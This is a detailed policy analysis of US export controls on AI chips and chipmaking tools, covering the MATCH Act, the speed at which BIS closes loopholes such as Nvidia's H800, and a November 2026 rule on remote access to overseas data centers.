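Neither Japan nor the Netherlands would have met this timetable in 2023. Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American rule and the Netherlands' 329 days after it, while the act allows at most 240. The allies now have licensing systems and could presumably move faster, but their new controls would have to cover more than the first round did, including servicing.

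Under the House text, if even one supplier country fails to comply, all servicing at the listed factories requires an American license, which the agencies must refuse. The agencies could then exempt countries that had complied, but they would not have to. Japan and the Netherlands therefore each have some reason to want the other to comply.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the act, argues that this part of the bill could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years by ending the constant servicing they need from their makers. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because many of the engineers who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese and could take jobs with the chip factories if their employers withdrew. Spare parts would be harder to replace, particularly the lasers that supply a lithography machine's light, although at least one Chinese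 company makes them. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese firms are close to the frontier in etching and deposition but have no real substitute for ASML's lithography machines. If that is right, the ban would do most of its damage in lithography, and Japan would give up sales of etching machines with less effect on China's chipmaking.

The House version of the act expires after five years, so it is less durable than the near-permanent limit on future presidents that ChinaTalk describes. An administration that disliked the act could also enforce it loosely.

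The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the last obstacle to adding it to the annual defense bill disappeared on December 3, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval. The defense bill includes language from the MATCH Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), but negotiators may have changed the terms since April. As of December 9, Congress had not yet held its final votes, which ABC News expected as soon as that week. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to lobby against the measure.

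### What the allies object to

The research firm Morningstar estimates that €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, equal to 15% to 21% of its 2025 total. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure at up to $9 billion, or about a quarter. These are upper limits, because Morningstar thinks demand is strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines elsewhere. Income from servicing machines already in China would be harder to replace, because the work is tied to where the machines are.

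The United States and its allies each think the controls favor the other's companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the act, complains in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American limits on tool sales are stricter than the allies' and that this "puts American companies last". He has a point about servicing, where American firms have to turn away work that Tokyo Electron can accept. But a ban on DUV lithography machines costs the Netherlands a great deal and American toolmakers almost nothing directly, because no American company sells machines that compete with ASML's.

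The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision for it. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely ill-advised". Other European governments support him and remember a similar dispute in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. The episode shows that allies can successfully refuse American demands, though ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is weak because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years and the Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security.

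Sudden changes in American policy make it harder for the allies to agree. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the open-ended permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their factories in China. Before the change took effect, it offered annual approvals instead. The American decision to license H200 sales to China also makes it harder for a Dutch minister to defend at home any new limits on ASML.

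Allies also face Chinese retaliation. Three days after the Dutch government published its DUV rule in June 2023, China announced license requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. China has already denounced the plan to put the MATCH Act and two other measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

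ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting tool sales will only push Chinese rivals to develop faster, an objection critics also raise to the chip controls. That risk is highest for tools that Chinese firms can nearly make and lowest for tools that may take them many years, such as advanced lithography machines.

If the Netherlands refused to comply, Washington could in theory fine ASML or cut it off from American parts, including the light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. But Intel and TSMC's factories in Arizona need ASML's machines, and so does TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. The Dutch government knows that a long dispute would hurt the industry the controls are meant to protect, so a compromise is likely. Perhaps the Dutch would restrict servicing at a short list of factories, and Washington would accept this as matching its own controls.

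## How quickly are gaps in the rules closed?

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned American companies against redesigning a chip to get under a limit: "I'm going to control it the very next day." *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes the remark. BIS had just taken almost a year to restrict the first such chip, Nvidia's A800. The US government can act within a day by writing to a single company, but a rule that binds every seller takes months to prepare.

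### From a letter to an act of Congress

An is-informed letter is the fastest way to impose a new license requirement. BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter *Trade Matters* (2022). On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the A100, the forthcoming H100 or any system containing them to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). BIS published a general rule 42 days later.

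A letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government had to write to AMD separately. A distributor with the same chips in its warehouse might not know the letter exists. BIS doesn't publish these letters, and outsiders learned of Nvidia's letter because Nvidia told its investors.

An Entity List addition is public and can take effect immediately. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State vote on additions, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) report that in October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries a month before the general rules in the same package took effect.

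Choosing which companies to list can take much longer. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that officials were considering several chipmakers linked to Huawei, including SwaySure and Qingdao Si'En. BIS listed both in December, about eight months later. When a foreign government blocks an end-use check, BIS's 2022 policy allows 60 days before BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, which mainly brings extra paperwork. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a second 60-day process before the company goes on the Entity List.

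For limits that apply to every seller, BIS has mostly used interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Most American agencies have to publish a proposal, consider comments and then usually wait 30 days before a rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from these requirements. It also prevents companies from challenging export controls in court on the ordinary ground that the agency acted unreasonably, though they can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorized. The president must notify two congressional committees in advance and explain the change.

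The main reason for this freedom is that buyers can learn from a public proposal what to stock up on. BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay to the October 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile supercomputer parts. It also acknowledged that longer notice helps companies comply.

Skipping public comments shortens only the last stage of making a rule. BIS officials told GAO that they received information from the National Security Council in January 2022 and began developing the first rule that spring. They consulted technical experts, and six other departments reviewed the draft before BIS released it in October.

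An ordinary rule, with public comment before it takes effect, would take even longer. Comments on the October 2023 chip rule were due that December. BIS answered some of them in April 2024 and was still reviewing the rest in October 2024, according to GAO. If BIS had waited for those answers before acting, Nvidia could have kept selling the A800 and H800 to China until at least April 2024. BIS sometimes publishes proposals first, but mostly when the goods are already under another control or the need is less urgent.

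An act of Congress is the slowest way to close a gap, but it is also the hardest measure for a later administration to undo. The Chip Security Act, for example, had not become law 19 months after senators introduced it, and even if it passed, the Commerce Department would need time to write the regulations. Congress is poorly placed to set technical limits itself, because it would have to pass another law each time a chip designer found a way around them.

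Informal announcements are quicker than any of these, but they also have legal limits. Commerce said in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

### How Nvidia fitted the H100 under the limit

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it crossed two thresholds: a processing score of 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second across all its connections to other chips except ordinary working memory. BIS cared about these connections because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

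An H100's two main connections carry a total of 1,028 gigabytes a second. NVLink, Nvidia's own link between neighboring chips, carries 900, and PCIe, a standard connection, carries 128. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, says Nvidia cut NVLink to 400 gigabytes a second for the H800, the Chinese version. That brought the total to 528, below the limit. CSIS gives a lower NVLink speed of 300, but either figure would have satisfied the rule. Nvidia had already slowed NVLink on the A100 to make the A800.

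| Chip | Connections, gigabytes a second | TPP | Controlled under the 2022 test | Controlled under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 664 | about 5,000 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 464 | about 5,000 | no | yes |
| H100 | 1,028 | about 15,800 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 528 | about 15,800 | no | yes |

The H800 was as fast as the H100 on the 16-bit calculations that matter most for AI. Nvidia slowed its 64-bit calculations, but those are mainly for scientific work. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and found ways to rely less on the H800's slower connections between chips. During training it avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations among several chips and requires constant communication. Instead, it gave different chips different layers of the model and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate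 while data was moving. Each eight-chip machine also had eight fast network cards to speed up traffic with other machines. Redesigning the software took skill, but the slower connections did not stop DeepSeek from training a large model.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to control a data-center chip. The H800 had more than three times that. To get a chip under the limit, Nvidia would now have to reduce the processing speed customers were paying for, rather than weaken a feature they could work around.

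BIS added performance density so that customers could not just buy more, smaller chips. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's roughly 814 square millimeters of silicon, so its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 19. BIS controls any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more, so the quarters would still be covered. Cutting the H100 into ten would bring each piece down to 1,580, just under the 1,600 minimum. A buyer could lawfully import the pieces, but would have to package and connect ten chips to match one H100, which would be expensive and slow down many kinds of work.

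This closed the gap that Nvidia had used to sell the H800, but the company soon designed another chip for China that complied. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just inside the new limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Since connection speed no longer counted, Nvidia restored NVLink to the full 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which is useful for running a trained model. But to comply with the new rule, Nvidia had to cut the chip's 16-bit speed to only about 15% of the H100's. The H20 stayed on sale for well over a year, until the government restricted it by a notice to Nvidia in April 2025.

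### How long did each gap last?

Nvidia's A800 chip became public in early November 2022, about a month after the rule it was designed to satisfy. The company announced the H800 the following March. BIS released new thresholds on October 17, 2023, and planned to apply them from November 17. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-center chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

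The table shows the time from the first public sign of a gap to the date sellers had to comply with the new restriction. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment.

| Gap | Visible | Closed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macau not covered by the 2022 rule | October 7, 2022 | mid-January 2023 | about 100 days |
| A800 | November 7, 2022 | October 23, 2023 | 350 days |
| H800 | March 21, 2023 | October 23, 2023 | 216 days |
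| High-bandwidth memory | July 31, 2024 | December 31, 2024 | 153 days |
| TSMC chips for Huawei, by letter | October 22, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | 20 days |
| TSMC chips for Huawei, by rule | October 22, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | 101 days |

Macau was the simplest gap to fix because BIS could add it to the territory covered by the controls without a new technical test. The A800 and H800 required new thresholds, which BIS spent months discussing with an advisory committee that included industry experts. Still, the law would have allowed BIS to act sooner by sending Nvidia another letter in November 2022, while that work continued.

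The memory gap was arguably open for much longer than the table shows. High-bandwidth memory reduces the time an AI processor spends waiting for data. CSIS puts its speed at 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times that of traditional memory. The October 2022 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying the fastest finished processors, but they could still buy this memory and put it in their own processors. The lag was nearly 27 months if counted from that rule instead of from the first press report of a planned control.

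BIS announced the memory control on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made most of the world's supply in 2023, so BIS could have covered nearly all of the trade during that month by sending each of them a letter.

In October 2024, it became public that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered similar chips from TSMC. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Within three weeks, the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced AI chips. The department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

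The letter stopped one manufacturer but did not help others recognize disguised orders. In October 2023, BIS had given manufacturers a warning sign to look for, which was more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory. BIS explained in its January 2025 rule why this failed. Some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a modest-looking piece of silicon and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes prevented the manufacturer from examining the design.

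BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip falls under paragraph a of the AI chip controls unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The manufacturer can rely on a trusted designer's account of the chip. Otherwise, it or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A transistor count is much easier to check than a customer's claim about performance.

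Part of the safeguard has not yet taken effect. Until April 2026, most designers based in Taiwan and certain friendly countries could qualify as trusted without applying to BIS if they agreed to give the manufacturer certain information. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline to December 31, 2026, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications. Designers who apply by then can keep their temporary status for another 180 days. The 101 days in the table therefore cover only the time to the first version of the safeguard.

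Other gaps were still open in 2026. American controls on chipmaking tools often depend on what a particular Chinese factory makes or who owns it. CSIS describes two SMIC factories, one for advanced chips and one for older kinds, joined by an overhead track that could carry silicon wafers between them, so a tool sold to the factory for older chips could in effect serve both. BIS addressed such connections in December 2024, but *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, still calls for controls that apply throughout China and depend on what a tool can do. It estimates that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines could print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Naming factories makes a rule easier to follow, but it also gives companies a reason to move work to factories that aren't on the list.

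### What buyers did in the meantime

Chinese companies used the time to place large orders. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. These purchases were lawful, and not all of them were stockpiling, because the companies needed chips anyway. But fear of new controls gave them a strong reason to buy early.

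The orders give a rough idea of how much more Nvidia would have shipped if the government had given advance notice. At $4 billion a year, Nvidia would have shipped about $11 million worth of chips a day to these four customers. A six-month comment period would have let through $2 billion worth, even without a rush to buy more. By making its rule effective 25 days early for Nvidia's main chips, the government may have stopped deliveries worth around $270 million. Acting before 2024 stopped more. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of October that Nvidia might have to cancel as much as $5 billion in orders.

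Memory was easier to stockpile because buyers could store it until they had processors to use it with. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling memory from Samsung ahead of the expected controls. One of its sources said China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had obtained 13 million memory stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors, which use eight each.

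Huawei got the other main part, processor dies, through the TSMC gap. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so these would be enough for about a million 910Cs. Both figures are uncertain, and some parts would fail during assembly. But if they are roughly right, Huawei had enough memory for all of its TSMC dies, with some left over for dies made in China.

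Most of this happened before the public knew about TSMC's orders, so Huawei benefited from the gap for longer than the 20 days it took to send a letter. A faster rule would have done little in this case unless someone had noticed the orders sooner. A manufacturer that has to ask questions before making a chip can catch such a customer much earlier than a laboratory that takes apart the finished product.

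### Should the limits change on a schedule?

After the October 2023 rules, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the industry could expect updates at least once a year. The case for regular updates rests partly on how fast chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubles every 1.43 years. After *t* years, the best chip has therefore pulled away from a fixed limit by a factor of:

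growth = 2^(t ÷ 1.43)

That is about 1.6 after one year and 7 after four. If the aim is to keep China as far behind as possible, a fixed limit becomes more effective over time without anyone rewriting it. But ordinary products eventually cross it too. The 4,800 TPP exemption for chips outside data centers is partly meant to keep the rule from gradually covering ordinary consumer chips. A yearly review could raise that figure when needed and also check for redesigned chips.

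If BIS tightened the rules on a fixed calendar, such as every October, buyers would know to order more chips each summer. BIS could reduce this problem by using the yearly update for corrections and higher limits, while keeping the right to tighten controls at any time.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), has proposed a formula instead. It would let American companies sell chips to China that are slightly better than the best it can mass-produce, so that Chinese customers keep buying American products. His original plan also limited China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's, according to the committee's summary. His later SCALE Act dropped that cap and would allow chips with up to 110% of the performance of China's best. If Chinese factories could mass-produce a chip with a TPP of 12,000, the limit would be 13,200.

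The formula would spare BIS from negotiating a new number each time, and companies could roughly predict how the number would change. But officials would still have to decide what counts as mass production and whether a processor containing TSMC dies was really Chinese. Their estimate would also have to keep up with Huawei, which has reasons to hide its output. The total cap would have been even harder to enforce, because estimates of smuggled computing power are very uncertain. A formula based on Chinese progress would also loosen the controls as China improved. That makes sense if the main aim is to protect American sales, but much less sense if it is to limit the power of Chinese AI.

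Companies have good reasons to want fewer changes. They told GAO the rules were so complex that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. Some stopped exporting until they understood what was allowed. Large manufacturers may have thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation of the rules. Frequent changes also make it harder for allies to keep their own lists in line with the American one.

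Speed also led to mistakes. In its October 2023 rule, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the connection-speed test, but the new thresholds in the same document omitted it. In April 2024, BIS corrected what it called "inadvertent errors" in the October rules. A short private review by engineers from several companies might have caught some of these mistakes without giving every buyer months of warning.

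The think tank IFP has proposed a White House team to monitor and respond to new threats to the controls. This could help more than a yearly deadline, because the longest delays came before BIS published anything. When a designer announced a new chip for China, the team could examine it and, if the design defeated the purpose of a limit, recommend a letter within weeks. BIS would need to publish a general rule soon afterward, so that other sellers knew about the restriction and allies had a text to copy.

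## What does the November 2026 rule on data centers and transit countries change?

A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia. The company sent its data and software there over a network and got the results back the same way. No smuggling was needed because the chips never entered China.

The legal gap goes back to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting out time on a chip is a service rather than the export of a good. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would train models for Chinese weapons or military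 intelligence, but ordinary commercial AI stayed outside the controls.

### How much computing did Chinese companies rent?

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not estimate the extent of remote access when it announced the new rule. The best public evidence is a handful of deals. In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. That November, it reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center.

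Larger companies rented far more. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on AI infrastructure outside China. If half of that went on eight-chip servers at $500,000 each, it would pay for about 54,000 chips.

Megaspeed's chips give another rough indication of how much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad. Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 of them at data centers. If they are the same mix of models as the 50,000 that were missing, they come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Alibaba and Megaspeed's other Chinese customers could have rented at most that much, since some chips may have served other companies or stood idle. With ByteDance's plans included, it seems plausible that Chinese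 companies were renting a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents abroad. Renting may therefore have mattered about as much as smuggling, though there is too little evidence for a proper estimate.

### A license for data centers with Chinese customers

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is 132 pages long, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, and BIS issued it without advance comment. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires. It covers the same chips as before, although the new name can suggest hypothetical future machines.

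Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The data center can be in any foreign country. The requirement applies to supplying the chip, and BIS did not declare that renting one out is an export. Applications get case-by-case review, so this is not a ban.

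"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The number of chips that takes is:

chips needed = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Nvidia rates the B200 at 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. About 330 B200s therefore reach the limit, and they fit into 42 ordinary eight-chip servers. Nvidia's GB200 systems use a faster version of the chip with a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of those are enough.

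| Group of chips | Approximate total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, for comparison | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 300 rented servers in Malaysia, if each held eight H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta | 92 million | 7.7 |
| Megaspeed's 86,000 cataloged chips, at several sites | 3 billion | 250 |

Every deal in the table exceeds the limit, but developers can still do useful work below it. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. With 759 chips of the same kind, training would take about five months instead of the two it took DeepSeek. But V3 dates from 2024, and a developer at the frontier needs far more chips. xAI, an American company, opened its Colossus data center that year with 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the limit.

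TPP measures how fast the chips could work, not how much work they do. On its face, the limit would allow a data center to rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company all year but not 800 for a weekend, even though the year-long rental would provide about 160 times as much computing. A limit based on TPP is easy to check, because an inspector only has to count chips and look up their rating, but it is a crude guide to what the customer could achieve.

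There is also some doubt about whether the limit applies to a data center's Chinese customers combined or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describes a total for the data center, so eight Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit. But the preamble refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity", and an operator could try to argue that each customer has its own allowance. BIS should settle this quickly, because a large data center could then serve dozens of Chinese companies without a license.

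### Linked data centers

A cloud company might try to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

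A Chinese company could still legally split its work by renting 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, giving it nearly four times the limit. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across them. But the company could run a finished model for millions of users, because each request can go to a separate site. It could also generate training data or try out many small models this way. The linking test probably slows the training of large models, BIS's main concern, more than their use.

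### Chips that are already there

Data centers often change customers, and under the November rule such a change can require a license. Suppose a company in Johor buys 2,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, then loses the banks and signs up Alibaba. The change of use can count as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved, and the company needs a license before it makes the switch. This is true even if it bought the chips from a dealer and never dealt with an American firm. It is also true if the chips are built into a foreign-made machine, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

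A data center that was already above the limit on November 19 must have a license, not just a pending application, within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS took 62 days on average to decide an application in 2025, so an operator whose application takes that long would have to apply by December 17, 2026.

The threat of losing access to chips works best against operators that want to keep growing, because they need Nvidia's next generation. An operator that already has all the chips it wants could accept the restriction and keep serving its Chinese customers for years, though it would risk trouble with spare parts and with American banks or suppliers. BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster understandably calls these claims "contestable", since BIS had told the industry for 17 years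 that such services were outside its rules.

Sellers got a smaller concession, a 30-day grace period for some shipments that were already on their way.

### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video on a social network or the products shown on a shopping site. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese users of foreign data centers, both depend on them, so the exception could cover much of the computing capacity they rent.

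The exception for recommender chips is also hard to police. Chips that rank videos in the evening can train a language model overnight, and a provider can usually see how busy its chips are but not what the customer is computing. BIS could make the exception safer through the licenses it issues elsewhere, for example by requiring an operator that also rents chips for other work to keep the recommender chips in a separate cluster and log large training jobs. Without such conditions, an operator would have to rely on the customer's description of its own work, the kind of assurance that failed in the smuggling cases.

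### Five more countries

Under the second main part of the rule, companies now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whoever the end customer is. BIS says the five have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". No license is needed for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the party shipping or transferring the chips reports the deals. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

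The two parts overlap, and the American exclusion applies only to the second.

| Buyer and location | Chinese customers above the limit? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company in Johor | no | no, but the shipper must report |
| American cloud company in Johor | yes | yes |
| Malaysian company in Johor | no | yes |
| Japanese company in Tokyo | no | no |
| Japanese company in Tokyo | yes | yes |

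American cloud companies gain an advantage in these five countries because they can install new chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS. The exclusion also has a security rationale, since American owners are within reach of American courts. But an American address is weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate. The Tampa property company and the Houston network both used American firms to place their orders, and a smuggler could now have a Texas company order servers supposedly for its own site in Malaysia. The monthly reports should help if BIS staff read them and question purchases such as 500 servers by a firm with no data center.

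The choice of countries is harder to judge. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence. The court cases clearly support including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and 50 of the servers in the Keelung indictment allegedly went through Indonesia. None of the prosecutions described so far involves Brazil. The list omits Japan, although the Keelung group allegedly sent eight servers through it and declared it as the destination of another 56. It also omits India, where C4ADS found restricted processors passing through.

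Smugglers will probably move to countries where no license is needed. The Commerce Secretary can respond by adding any country to the five, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This should be quicker than writing a new rule, though adding Japan or India would cause much more diplomatic trouble than adding a small trading hub.

BIS also threatened governments that "tolerate evasion". Consequences could include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements and a lower standing in the American control system. Companies and individuals could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans. The reach of the threat depends on what "tolerate" means. Singapore prosecutes fraud in chip sales but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. An American official could call that cooperation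 or tolerance, depending on relations between the two governments.

A third, smaller part of the rule covers chip designers. If a designer or its parent is in a country subject to the license requirement, as the five now are, manufacturers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip. Without this change, a Chinese group could set up a design firm in Singapore and order processors from TSMC, much as the China-based firm Sophgo is suspected of doing for Huawei. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme.

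### Can BIS enforce it?

Only the operator of a data center knows how many chips each customer uses. Nvidia and the server builders know about the original sale, while BIS knows what is in the license application and what it learns from inspections the host country allows. A truthful operator can total its customers' chip use from billing records in an afternoon. To catch an operator that lies, BIS needs outside auditors or its own inspectors, and its 25 officers abroad will not be able to check many billing systems.

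Chinese customers can also hide who they are. BIS expects data centers and exporters to look into direct and indirect ownership, and the license requirement covers indirect access, so it still applies if a Singapore company rents the chips and sublets them to a firm in Shanghai. But the data center has to discover the arrangement, and a new company with a nominee shareholder may pass its checks. Loans are another difficulty. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money against Megaspeed's Malaysian business, which could have given Alibaba considerable influence without making it the parent company.

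Some companies may move their headquarters out of China. Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Such a company can fall outside the control if its ultimate parent is also outside China, even when most of its engineers and investors are Chinese. BIS could look at where managers make decisions, but that takes an investigation, and many honest companies have offices and owners in several countries.

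The number of applications may be less of a problem than it first appears. In early 2025, Malaysia was importing graphics processors at a rate equal to nearly 39,000 servers a year. If each license covered 100 servers, BIS would receive 390 applications for Malaysia, compared with the 30,500 it handled for all goods in 2025. If the average order were eight servers, it would receive nearly 4,900, adding 16% to the workload of a licensing staff that has barely grown in a decade. The true figure is probably closer to 390, because large operators buy most of the chips and American operators need no license.

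But each application will take more work than a typical one. For a data center with Chinese customers, officials have to judge what the computing is for, who owns the customer and whether the operator could detect a change. BIS staff must also answer thousands of questions from exporters about a text that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff may have had little part in choosing the words, though outside drafting is not necessarily bad.

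Licensing will help even if officials approve nearly everything, because BIS will learn from the applications who wants chips in the five countries. The monthly reports will cover the American buyers. Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of buyers. BIS should now be able to compile one for new shipments, and it could attach a condition to each license that lets it share the buyer's name with the Malaysian authorities.

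The rule covers only overseas data centers, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia or Texas. Those sites are less worrying than a warehouse in Johor because American officials can inspect them and subpoena their records, but the customer gets the same computing power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control remote access. That power would be a firmer legal basis than a condition on the sale of the chip.

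### How governments and companies responded

In a statement on November 16, Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said that it did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The two governments then agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

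Wong's offer could matter more than the license requirement, because a standing agreement on inspections would give BIS officers a faster way into Singapore's data centers than they had with Megaspeed. Singapore presumably hopes for easier licensing in return.

Malaysia first asked what the rule required. Its trade minister, Johari, said he would notify the 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support for companies. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim raised Malaysia's position with President Trump at a summit in Manila. The Straits Times reports that Anwar had concerns about the data center restrictions but cited a $15 billion Google project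 as an example of the American investment Malaysia wants to keep. Google needs no license for its own chips there unless it serves enough Chinese customers, so Malaysia's locally owned data centers have more to lose than Google, its largest American investor.

China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

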